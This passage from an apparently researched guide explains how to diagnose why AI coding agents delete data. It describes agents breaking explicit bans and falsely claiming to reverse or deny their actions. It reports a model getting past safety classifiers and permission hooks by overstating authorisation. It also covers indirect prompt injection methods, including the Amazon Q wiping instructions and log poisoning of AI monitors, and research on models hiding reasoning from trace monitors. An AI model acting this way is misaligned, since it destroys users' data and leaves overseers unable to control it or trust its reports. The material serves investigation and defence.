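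| Reward exploitation | Met a visible target, such as passing tests, without solving the problem | 122 | 22.3% |
| Contextual retrieval failure | Lost track of the real state of the system in long sessions or between sessions | 105 | 19.2% |
| Safety guardrail over-triggering | Mistook a harmless task for a forbidden one | 15 | 2.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident has 1.6 factors on average. The largest factor combines several explanations of why bans fail. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a model that favours its task and drops constraints such as "do not modify the database" from its "active context". That could mean that compaction removed the ban, that the agent overlooked it, or that the agent knowingly put the task first.

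The paper acknowledges that public reports rarely include execution traces, so its account of what happened inside the model is an inference. The researchers tried to separate model faults from harness faults in only 15 incidents. They attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, and they call this result preliminary.

An incident from September 2025 shows how much the wording of a ban can matter. A developer using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare wrote: "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed `wrangler.toml`, an existing configuration file, after which the system failed to start. According to the developer, the agent also falsely claimed to have reversed the change. Separately, it added a software library that did not work on Cloudflare, which crashed the live service.

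The agent may have known about the ban without realizing that it applied. The developer considered the ban clear, and "only add" does seem to rule out editing an existing file, but an agent could have taken "code" to exclude configuration, or thought that its new code needed a new setting. If its reasoning instead included "I'm not supposed to touch existing files, but this won't run otherwise", it knew the ban applied and overrode it. The false claim about the reversal came after the change, so it cannot show which happened.

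In another incident, an agent deleted part of a filter for offensive usernames, apparently because it mistook the list of offensive words for harmful content. The user reported selecting "NO" when the agent asked for permission. A refusal at that moment is hard to overlook, so the agent may have recognised it and gone ahead anyway. But the harness should also have blocked the action, so an investigator would have to check whether it passed the refusal to the agent and whether it ran the command despite the refusal.

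These incidents come from users' own reports, which often leave out the exact prompt and tend to describe severe, visible failures. Many concern Claude Code, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to its popularity and busy issue page. They did not collect successful sessions, so nobody can calculate from their data how often agents break bans. In two checks on 30 and 39 issues, the annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author's labels, but those labels could still be wrong where a report leaves out the prompt.

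One kind of failure in the study may have become rarer. "Contextual forgetting", in which an agent loses track of the project's history and overrides constraints set earlier in the session, accounts for 89 incidents. It peaked at 22 labels in September 2025, then fell every month to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer context windows may explain the decline, but the reports don't consistently name the model version. Longer context windows would also make compaction less frequent.

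### What the companies' tests measure

A system card is a company's description of a model and its safety tests. Unlike bug reports, these tests can include runs in which nothing went wrong. A test of how often a model breaks a ban on deletion would have to forbid the deletion explicitly, make it useful for the task, and check that the ban was still in the context when the agent acted. The figures below cover related behaviour but do not isolate that situation.

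OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes how the company trained the model and then tested it for destructive actions. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 on the test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, where higher is better, according to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI. GPT-5.2-Codex, the version just before GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.76. But the danger OpenAI describes is that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide a destructive operation, so the score is more relevant to agents that interpret a request too broadly than to agents that do what they were told not to do.

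OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office environments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra triggered about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how often Astra deleted data.

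A different OpenAI test comes closer to measuring whether a model obeys a ban. It checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI built it after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. But staying within an authorised target is different from obeying a ban on deleting data inside it. A result of 0% also doesn't rule out failures, since zero failures in 100 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

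Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. *Overview*, a third-party guide to the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 0.8% rate of destructive actions, down from 25% two generations earlier. It presents the rate as a general measure and doesn't say whether anyone had forbidden the actions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to "ignore explicit constraints". The card's summary doesn't give a rate.

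The same card describes Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission hooks, which are checks the harness runs before allowing an action. Sometimes the model did so by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). A long session contains many completions, so the rate per session could be much higher, almost 1% if each session had 100 completions.

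Anthropic replaced this model in November with the one described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures are for an older model.

### Bad disposition or weak instruction-following

If the records show that an agent recognised a ban and deleted the data anyway, it may have a bad disposition, meaning that it tends to put its aims above limits it knows about. Or it may be weak at following instructions. On the second interpretation, a ban is one of many pieces of text that influence the next command, and a model may restate it correctly but still fail to follow it when the task calls for the banned action.

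Anthropic has published some evidence for the first interpretation. *Claude Fable 5*, its system card from June 2026, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses, which examine a model's internal activity as well as its text, indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them. If that is right, forgetting does not explain those actions. The workarounds by Mythos 5.1 are also hard to explain as forgetting, because an agent that has forgotten a restriction has little reason to exaggerate its permission.

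A disposition can be bad without being hostile. Anthropic found that the workarounds served the user's task, not a separate goal. An employee who forges a signature to finish a client's project on time isn't trying to harm the client, but the client would still want to know that the employee does such things.

The second interpretation fits many incidents in which the connection between the rule and the command was unclear, such as the edited configuration file. Wang and colleagues' simulations also support it somewhat. Naming the hazard after each tool output helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than repeating the rule did, which suggests that the model had trouble connecting the rule with what it was about to do. The other models improved less, so this explanation may not apply to them.

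Better test scores don't show which of the two views is right, because training can improve a model's priorities as well as its skill. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on OpenAI's system card, objects to broad claims about alignment based on counts from everyday tasks. The objection is reasonable here because a ban seldom keeps an agent from succeeding at everyday tasks, so a model with a bad disposition would have few occasions to show it.

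A more informative experiment would compare two equally clear bans placed in the same part of the context, one on the easiest way to finish the task and one on something the agent does out of habit but doesn't need to do, such as reformatting a file. A model that is weak at following instructions should break both fairly often, while a model that puts the task first should mainly break the first. The experiment would also need to allow a slower way to finish, since otherwise the agent has to choose between obeying the ban and completing the task.

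In a single incident, the strongest evidence of a bad disposition would be deliberate evasion before the loss, where the agent acknowledges the ban, is blocked, and then disguises the command or invents a permission to get past the block. If the agent mentions the ban in its reasoning but misapplies it, that would point to weak instruction-following. But one clear case of evasion shows only that the model can behave this way. An investigator would need to see the same model do it repeatedly, in different tasks and under differently worded bans, to call it a disposition.

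## Fifth diagnosis: someone else's instructions reached the agent

An agent that deletes a database against its user's wishes may be following instructions from someone else. Coding agents read web pages, bug reports, project files and the output of earlier commands, and any of these can contain instructions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instructions in text the agent will read, rather than giving them to the agent directly.

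The attack is possible because the harness puts instructions and data into one context, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces the difficulty to this mixture. The user's request and a stranger's comment on a bug report both reach the model as text. Labels can mark which is which, but nothing forces the model to respect them. The descriptions of what each tool does also enter the context, so anyone who can alter one can give the model instructions before the user has asked for anything.

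### What the investigator has to establish

A deletion came from an injected instruction if four things are true:

1. A passage in the context calls for the destructive act or steers the agent towards it.
2. Neither the user nor the operator, meaning whoever set up the agent, wrote or approved the passage.
3. The agent read the passage before it changed course.
4. Without the passage, the agent would not have deleted the data.

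Finding a hostile passage is not enough to make this diagnosis, because agents often recognise and reject such passages. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of these attacks, includes a run in which the agent read a planted request to enable remote access, described it as social engineering and carried on with its documentation work. In another run, the agent read a planted claim that it had to check some cloud credentials first, and repeated the claim in its next thought. It copied the credentials into a project file and then returned to its task. The order of events in that run is good evidence that the planted text caused the copying, because the agent began to talk about credentials immediately after reading it.

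Showing that a passage influenced the agent isn't enough either, because ordinary information also changes what an agent does. An agent that reads "disk full" may start looking for files to delete. Removing that message in a re-run would then prevent the deletion, even though nobody had planted it.

### Tracing each passage to its source

The investigator starts with the exact context the agent had when it deleted the data and traces each passage to its source. A passage may have come from the harness's standing instructions, the user, a rule file, a tool description or the result of a particular tool call.

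The next step is to find out who wrote the instruction. For a project file, Git shows which commit added each line. The person committing can enter any author name, so the hosting service's record of which account uploaded the commit is better evidence. For a bug report, the investigator needs the account that posted it and the edit history. For a web page, the investigator needs the copy the agent received, because the page may have changed since.

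In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work. Their program starts from the damage, such as a deleted file, and finds the last user request before it. It uses the agent's reasoning records to work out which earlier result led to each tool call. It then checks whether the request authorised each call's action, target and conditions, and traces the unauthorised calls back to their origin. If the origin is outside material, the program reports an injection and where the material entered. Otherwise it reports no injection, since the agent may have misunderstood the task or made a mistake carrying it out.

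In a test on 100 attacks hidden among five months of ordinary logs, the program found the right entry point in 94%. Two general-purpose agents that read the raw logs, Codex and OpenClaw, found it in 70% and 69%. In a separate set of 100 attacks, the program's accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when it linked tool calls only by their order in time, without the reasoning records.

However, all of these cases were successful attacks. On harmless sessions, Yao and colleagues measured how often the program wrongly marked a single step as unauthorised (3.5%), but they did not trace those steps to a source. Their results therefore don't show how often the program would wrongly identify a harmless web page as the source.

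*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes another gap in ordinary logs. A log may show that an agent fetched a page and later sent an e-mail, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) deals with this by recording which tool produced each value in a risky call and tracking material that the agent read but did not name as a source. At PocketOS, such a record would have shown where the agent got the volume's ID.

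### Injections that look like another diagnosis

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions. Five cover whether the system trusts the source, whether the attack comes in one piece or several, whether the user can see the text, whether a person could understand it, and whether it lets the agent finish the user's task. The other four are especially relevant to diagnosis because they can make an injection look like an ordinary mistake. The deletions in this table are invented.

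| Property of the injection | Example | What it resembles | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on a condition | A planted note applies only when the user asks for a new release, and the agent then deletes old backups | A broad reading of the release request, since the agent had read the note earlier without reacting | Re-runs with the same request and system state, with and without the note |
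| It stays close to the user's topic | The user asks for more disk space, and planted text lists customers' uploads as temporary files | A false picture of the uploads | The history of the text, including who added it |
| It alters only a command's arguments | The user asks the agent to delete a test database, and planted text supplies the ID of the live one | A false picture, or a slip in the command | A record of where the ID came from |
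| It changes what the agent remembers | Planted text makes the agent save a rule, which leads to a deletion in a later session | Obedience to the user's own standing rule | The history of the memory file and the transcript of the earlier session |

Chang and colleagues wrote for people who build defences, and they don't rank these properties by difficulty. But their real cases show how a transcript can mislead. In one, a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot wrote the summary and asked whether it was helpful. The user's answer met a condition the attacker had set, so Copilot stored a malicious instruction that affected later conversations. An investigator with only a later conversation would see the stored instruction but not the document it came from.

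They also rewrote 40 test attacks so that each took effect only under a certain condition, stayed on topic and changed only the content of an action. GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all 40 originals, but seven of the new versions succeeded. Eight succeeded against a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task. Chang and colleagues explain that a conditional injection stays inactive if the test doesn't meet its condition. An investigator's re-run can miss the injection for the same reason.

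The agent's final message may also hide the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants usually had to make an agent do harm and keep any sign of it out of the reply. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers seldom can, and the models date from 2025, so the rates are an unreliable guide to how often such attacks succeed today. But the successful attacks show that a reply with nothing suspicious in it is poor evidence against an injection.

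### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker planted data-deletion instructions in Amazon Q Developer, an AWS coding agent distributed as an extension for the code editor VS Code.

The attacker first needed access to the extension's public code repository. AWS's automatic build service, CodeBuild, could run code from a pull request (a change proposed by an outsider), and that code could read the repository's access token from the computer's memory (AWS, 2025). AWS admits in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the token had inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

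Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* gives more detail from public GitHub records. On 13 July, an account called lkmanka58 put the planted instructions in a script file. Twenty minutes later, the same account added a downloader that copied this file into the extension, but only in production builds, so tests would not reveal it. The commit that added the downloader had the same message as another person's harmless commit. AWS released version 1.84.0 on 17 July and replaced it about 31 hours later.

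The code was meant to start Amazon Q with every tool approved and no confirmation prompts. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the instructions told the agent to return the computer to a nearly new state and delete files and cloud resources. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", and claimed to have simply submitted a pull request in late June. Zenity Labs looked for the pull request and found no activity by that account in the repository that month. That doesn't disprove the claim, because the hacker could have used another account.

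AWS says that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' environments. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist quoted in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, doubts that the company could know this. The planted instructions told the agent to log its deletions in a file on the user's own computer, which AWS could not inspect. The objection would be strong if AWS had relied on an absence of complaints, but AWS argues that the code could not run. Outsiders can test that by running version 1.84.0 in a disposable virtual machine, using the digital fingerprint AWS published to check that they have the exact file. The Stack reports that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's account, but it names nobody who lost data, and most likely no data was lost.

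This injection was unusual because the extension would have supplied the text as the opening request, where the user's words normally go, instead of the agent finding it in a document. A program like AgentTracer assumes that the user's request is genuine, so it would have found that the deletions matched the request. The investigator therefore also has to trace the request to its source. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that "AI wasn't the problem" and blamed the leaked credential. He is right about the fix, since tighter control of the token would have stopped the attack whatever the planted code did.

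### Honest text that leads to a deletion

Suppose an agent repairing a project reads in the README, the file that introduces a project to developers, that a database reset fixes most start-up errors. It runs the reset and destroys data the user needed. All four conditions could be true: the README called for the reset, the user didn't write the README, the agent read it just beforehand, and the agent might have tried something else without it. AgentTracer's rule would probably also report an injection. But the passage is not an injected instruction, because its author wanted to help developers. The better diagnosis is a false picture if the agent thought the database held only test data, or a broad reading if it knew otherwise.

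It is harder to establish why someone wrote an instruction than where it came from. Text is suspicious if it addresses AI agents, is hidden from human readers or makes no sense as advice to a developer. If maintainers wrote a line years before coding agents existed, they almost certainly wrote it in good faith. But visible, sensible advice can still be malicious, as on-topic attacks show, so an investigator should check who added it and whether that person has made similar changes elsewhere.

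An outdated rule file is easier to classify. If the user once wrote "always recreate the database before testing" and the project later moved to a shared database, the instruction came from the user, and the cause is that the agent, and perhaps the user, had an outdated picture of the environment. The investigator should still check that line's history, because an attacker could have added it to a file the user mostly wrote.

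A colleague's request is the hardest of these cases because it depends on authority within the organisation. If a colleague files a bug report asking for an old storage folder to be removed, and the user tells the agent to deal with the report, the user has probably approved the removal. If the agent only came across the report while doing something else, it had no such approval, but the colleague was not attacking anyone. AgentTracer sensibly allows a file that the user tells the agent to follow to supply the steps of the task, but allows another file mentioned in it to supply only data.

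Automatic detectors are unreliable at making these distinctions. *AlignSentinel* (2026) uses examples of helpful advice in tool output, such as a suggestion to restart something, because detectors could easily misclassify it as an attack. Some detectors even flag text that contains no instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), false alarm rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from 0% to over 90% across detectors. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of tool outputs in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. At a 30% rate, a harmless session with 50 tool results would produce about 15 false alarms.

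### Missing context and hostile logs

An investigator can rule out an injection only by checking everything that reached the agent, including earlier sessions if the agent keeps a memory. This takes the complete context of every step, because compaction may have removed the planted passage while leaving its effect in a summary. The investigator also needs the raw text, because invisible characters can disguise commands in files that coding agents read, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025).

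If some of the context is missing, the investigator has to consider how likely an attack was. Google searched an archive of public web pages and found several sites that tried to make AI agents delete all of a user's files. Google thought these attempts were unlikely to succeed, and most seemed to be experiments or pranks. Malicious injections of all kinds rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive left out most social media and could not include private code repositories. The findings still suggest that an unexplained deletion is more likely to have another cause, unless the agent had been reading material that strangers could edit.

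Planted text can also mislead an AI system that investigates the loss. Attackers can easily get text into logs because, as *LogJack* (2026) explains, many applications record whatever input caused an error. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in security logs and asked gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, to analyse them. False claims of authority led it to label 68% of malicious entries harmless. When it wrote summaries, fake end-of-log markers succeeded in 96% of cases, usually by making it omit the attack or play it down. Limiting the model to fixed answers reduced the success rate to 38%. Newer models may do better, but they are not necessarily immune.

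*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) shows two ways such a check can fail. A model compared tools' descriptions with their code to find planted text. In two of 377 attacks, the text partly took over the checking model, which returned no usable verdict. In 14 others, the model missed the text and passed the tool as harmless, which is worse for an investigation because nothing looks wrong. An investigator can still use a model to search a long transcript, but the model should quote the passages it relies on, and a person should read them in context in the original log.

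## What the agent's own explanation is worth

After a deletion, users usually start by asking the agent why it did it. An investigator should weigh the agent's answer separately from its reasoning trace, which the model writes before it acts. The trace may have helped to produce the command, but the answer cannot have, because it was written afterward. Replit's agent was explaining itself after the fact when it told Lemkin that it had "panicked". If it had written "the database looks empty, so a reset is harmless" just before the command, that would have been part of the reasoning trace.

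### How an agent explains a deletion afterwards

When the user asks why the agent deleted the data, the harness adds the question to the context and the model writes a reply, as it would at any other step. The model's only record of the deletion is what remains of the transcript in that context, so it writes an account that fits the transcript. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes such an explanation as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. The computation may draw on whatever inside the model led to the original answer, or it may build a plausible story from the answer alone, and a reader cannot tell which happened.

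The transcript may also have gaps. Compaction may have removed the tool result that misled the agent, and some harnesses drop earlier reasoning from the context, so the model has to explain a command without seeing the reasoning that preceded it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent answer may leave out the stored memory, document or tool output responsible. Operators may then retrain a model when they needed to isolate a bad memory.

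The wording of the question can also affect the agent's explanation. "Why did you ignore the freeze?" suggests a diagnosis, and the agent can agree with it without finding any support in the transcript.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that gave several explanations of one incident. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a university laboratory, had orders not to install a certain tool. Six hours after that order, the head of the laboratory sent it an article about the tool and, during the discussion, wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent then installed 107 software components and overwrote the list of those already installed.

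When the head of the laboratory stopped it, the agent said it had mistaken "continue" for permission, which would mean it had interpreted the instruction broadly. In an unprompted report to another agent, it wrote that the process had failed because a dependency was missing, as if the job were only unfinished. In a later structured interview, it described a policy violation and said the benefits were so great that they surely cancelled the earlier order, which sounds more like overriding a ban.

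Cuadros and Maiga based their reconstruction on shell history, messages and files, and treated the interview only as self-report. They recommend structured questions because an unprompted report may repeat the framing the agent had during the incident. However, asking about a violation also makes the agent more likely to describe one.

The transcript contains better evidence. The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" just before the first command. It referred to an approval before anyone had objected, which gives the first explanation some support that the other two lack. The agent could still have been using the word "continué" as a pretext.

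### False confessions and false denials

An agent may even admit to a fault that doesn't exist. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks and 14 models in Claude Code. In each run, the work was verifiably correct, but the agent then received a message blaming it for a later problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent couldn't access the fact that would have settled the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

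Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the false blame in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41% and the small model Qwen-3.5-9B in 69%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose to 55% in the Hermes harness. Another model judged whether an agent had accepted the blame, and it agreed with experts in 85% of the runs they checked. A rule that the agent needed new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced false confessions from 39% to 17% across two of the models.

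After a real deletion, the agent usually did run the command, so its admission is often true. It can also check more than it could in these tasks. The results are therefore most relevant to the agent's stated reason for the deletion, especially if the user suggested that reason.

Questioning an agent can also cause damage. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol damaged the correct work in 48% of runs, and even Sonnet 5 did so in 12.5%, because the agents still had their tools and tried to fix what they had been blamed for. An investigator should first save the transcript and the state of the system, then question a copy of the session that has no tools.

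Agents also fail to admit what they did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined runs in which models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests, for instance by attacking a computer other than the target. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently acknowledge this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they described a forbidden action as permitted, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding.

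An agent may also falsely deny what it did. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes an agent that stopped a group of servers without authorisation, asked for permission afterwards and was refused. It then reported that it had not stopped them, but the environment's log showed that it had. Such a report can mislead an investigator about what happened as well as why.

### Explanations tested against a known cause

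To test whether a model can explain its own error, researchers need to know the cause independently of the model's explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found causes by editing prompts and measuring how often the behaviour changed. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It said `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`. The misleading names were therefore a cause of the error.

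Another test used questions containing a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. Comparing a model's answers with and without the hint showed whether the hint had changed them. Qwen3.5-397B's explanations were right about the hint's influence 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model given the same transcript, was right 64% of the time. Training on examples of explained behaviour raised Qwen3.5-397B's score to 68% but did not improve the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

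Another experiment tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and, in separate versions, each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both models are small, and earlier studies with hints had mixed results, so large models may still have some self-knowledge. But on this evidence, an agent's explanation of a deletion deserves little more weight than one from a stranger who has read the transcript.

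*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations helped both people and other models predict what a model would do when the question changed, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed it. An explanation that describes a model's habits well can still be wrong about a particular deletion. Karvonen and colleagues found that the explanations their trained models wrote helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often false.

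A clear admission of error is not evidence of good judgement either. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers to their authors' ages, then revealed the correct matches and asked what had led to each guess. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had been the least accurate model and the most confident when it first saw the answers. With only three texts, the study cannot show how common this is. It also relied on counting words in the explanations and did not test whether stereotyping had caused the errors.

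### What a trace can show before the deletion

A reasoning trace written before a command can help distinguish several of the diagnoses, because it may record the agent's intended target, its assumptions about the system and any ban it had in mind. The investigator can compare each of these with the command that followed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests such a comparison for reasoning that agents record about their own work. For example, if an agent writes that it will rule out a network problem, the investigator can see whether it then ran a network check.

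Traces sometimes contain the evidence an investigator needs. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A similar trace before a deletion would suggest that the agent had considered a ban and overridden it.

A trace may also preserve what a final report omits. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on projects containing a file that ran in place of the software module they meant to load. The file's code executed in 62 runs. Agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of these runs, but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. In some of the 46 runs, they expressed this awareness only after the code had executed, so an investigator has to check the order of events.

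*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when models reason in human language, reading their traces gives people an unusual chance to notice an intention to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will escape notice and the opportunity may not last.

### What a trace can leave out

Most experiments that test whether traces reveal what influenced an answer also use hints. If a hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises two such studies (Turpin et al., 2023; Chen et al., 2025), in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it.

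How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If coding agents behave similarly, an agent could discuss a suspicious error message at length in its trace but omit the convenient note that led it to the wrong database. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than comparable models without reasoning, but that study tested only hints about the user's own opinion.

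*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research suggesting that traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer. An agent may have to write down several steps to work out which of 40 branches are stale, but it can decide that deleting them is allowed without writing anything. The trace is therefore probably better evidence of how the agent chose what to delete than of why it thought it had permission.

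Sometimes an agent writes no reasoning for the relevant step. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating, because the model varies how much reasoning it writes at each step. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. An ordinary user is unlikely to have better access, and an on-screen summary may omit the relevant reasoning.

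A belief that an agent states in its trace may also be convenient for the task. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes how Anthropic changed its explanation of why its models broke into real systems in several incidents during cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 the company mainly blamed the harness and its own operations rather than misaligned models, partly because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Likewise, if a coding agent writes "this is only staging" in its trace, that is evidence that it misunderstood where it was working, but the investigator should also check whether it dismissed earlier tool results that suggested otherwise.

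This evidence may become less useful as models improve. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their traces contained, which was reassuring because it would be hard for such a model to deliberately keep something out of its trace.

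By November OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some kinds of training can increase this control, and that better base models can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

On 2 December, AISI published similar results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). The paper reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. The previous best was about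 six minutes. Deciding to delete a folder usually takes far less thought than solving either kind of problem, so a capable agent's short, innocent-looking trace may leave out the reasons for the deletion.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. This ability matters less for an accidental deletion, because a coding agent doesn't normally have instructions to hide anything. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) notes that the research gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

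### Rules for weighing the two kinds of testimony

| | Reasoning trace before the deletion | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What it supports alone | The agent had put this target, assumption or ban into words before it acted | Nothing about the cause, but it may suggest where to look |
| What needs a system log | Whether the command ran, what it removed and whether the assumption was true | Any claim about what the agent ran, what was lost and what survived |
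| What silence shows | No written evidence that the agent considered the matter | Nothing about whether the omitted cause played a part |

A system log cannot confirm an agent's motive. Suppose an agent writes that it will delete data despite a ban because the tests won't pass otherwise. The log can show that the deletion followed, but not that the failing tests were the reason. Confirming that requires replaying the run with the tests passing to see whether the agent still deletes the data.

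A later explanation is most useful when it contains a detail that someone can look up. If an agent writes, "I thought the volume was staging because the configuration file listed it there," the investigator should check whether the agent read that file before the deletion and whether the file contained the volume's ID. If the agent first opened the file after the user's question, the explanation cannot be right as it stands. The most valuable part of the PocketOS confession is the agent's admission that it had not checked whether the ID was shared, because a transcript could confirm or refute that more readily than "I violated every principle I was given."

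The investigator can ask the agent several times why it destroyed the data, in both neutral and accusing terms, to see how much the answer depends on the wording. If the explanation changes each time, the investigator should discard it as evidence of motive. A consistent explanation may still be false, because the agent may infer the same plausible story from the transcript every time. It also helps to give the transcript to a different model and ask it the same question. If that model offers the same explanation, the agent has probably added nothing that an outsider could not infer.

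A trace that never mentions a ban doesn't show that the ban was missing from the agent's context or that the agent overlooked it. The omission is stronger evidence if the agent had mentioned the ban before every earlier deletion and stopped doing so after a compaction. The investigator should then compare the contexts before and after the compaction.

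## What re-running the agent can show

Re-running the agent tests a diagnosis against what the agent does, so it relies less on the agent's own explanation. The investigator restores the context and environment to their state just before the deciding step and runs the agent many times from there. The investigator then changes one thing and repeats the same number of runs. If the agent deletes the data much less often, the thing that was changed was probably a cause.

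### Setting up the comparison

The step that caused the deletion may come long before it. In the run where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, a replay of only the last few steps would have begun with the mistake from step 2 already made. The investigator should therefore start the replay before the suspected error. It should run on an isolated machine with copies of the data, because the agent may well delete everything again.

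The unchanged runs come first. If the agent deletes nothing in 50 of them, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 6%, so this result isn't enough to clear the agent. But with no deletions in the unchanged runs, comparing them with changed runs can't show whether a change prevents deletions.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Broad reading | Narrow the verb, for example from "clean up" to "delete the temporary files in" | The agent keeps to the narrower task |
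| False picture | Correct the fact, for example by labelling the volume as production in the tool result | The agent leaves the data alone, although the request is the same |
| Ineffective prohibition | Restate the ban just before the deciding step | The agent obeys, which suggests that the ban was missing or had lost its influence |
| Injected instruction | Replace the foreign passage with harmless text of the same length | The agent no longer turns to the deletion |
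| Execution fault | Nothing: run the original command without the model | The command causes the same extra damage |

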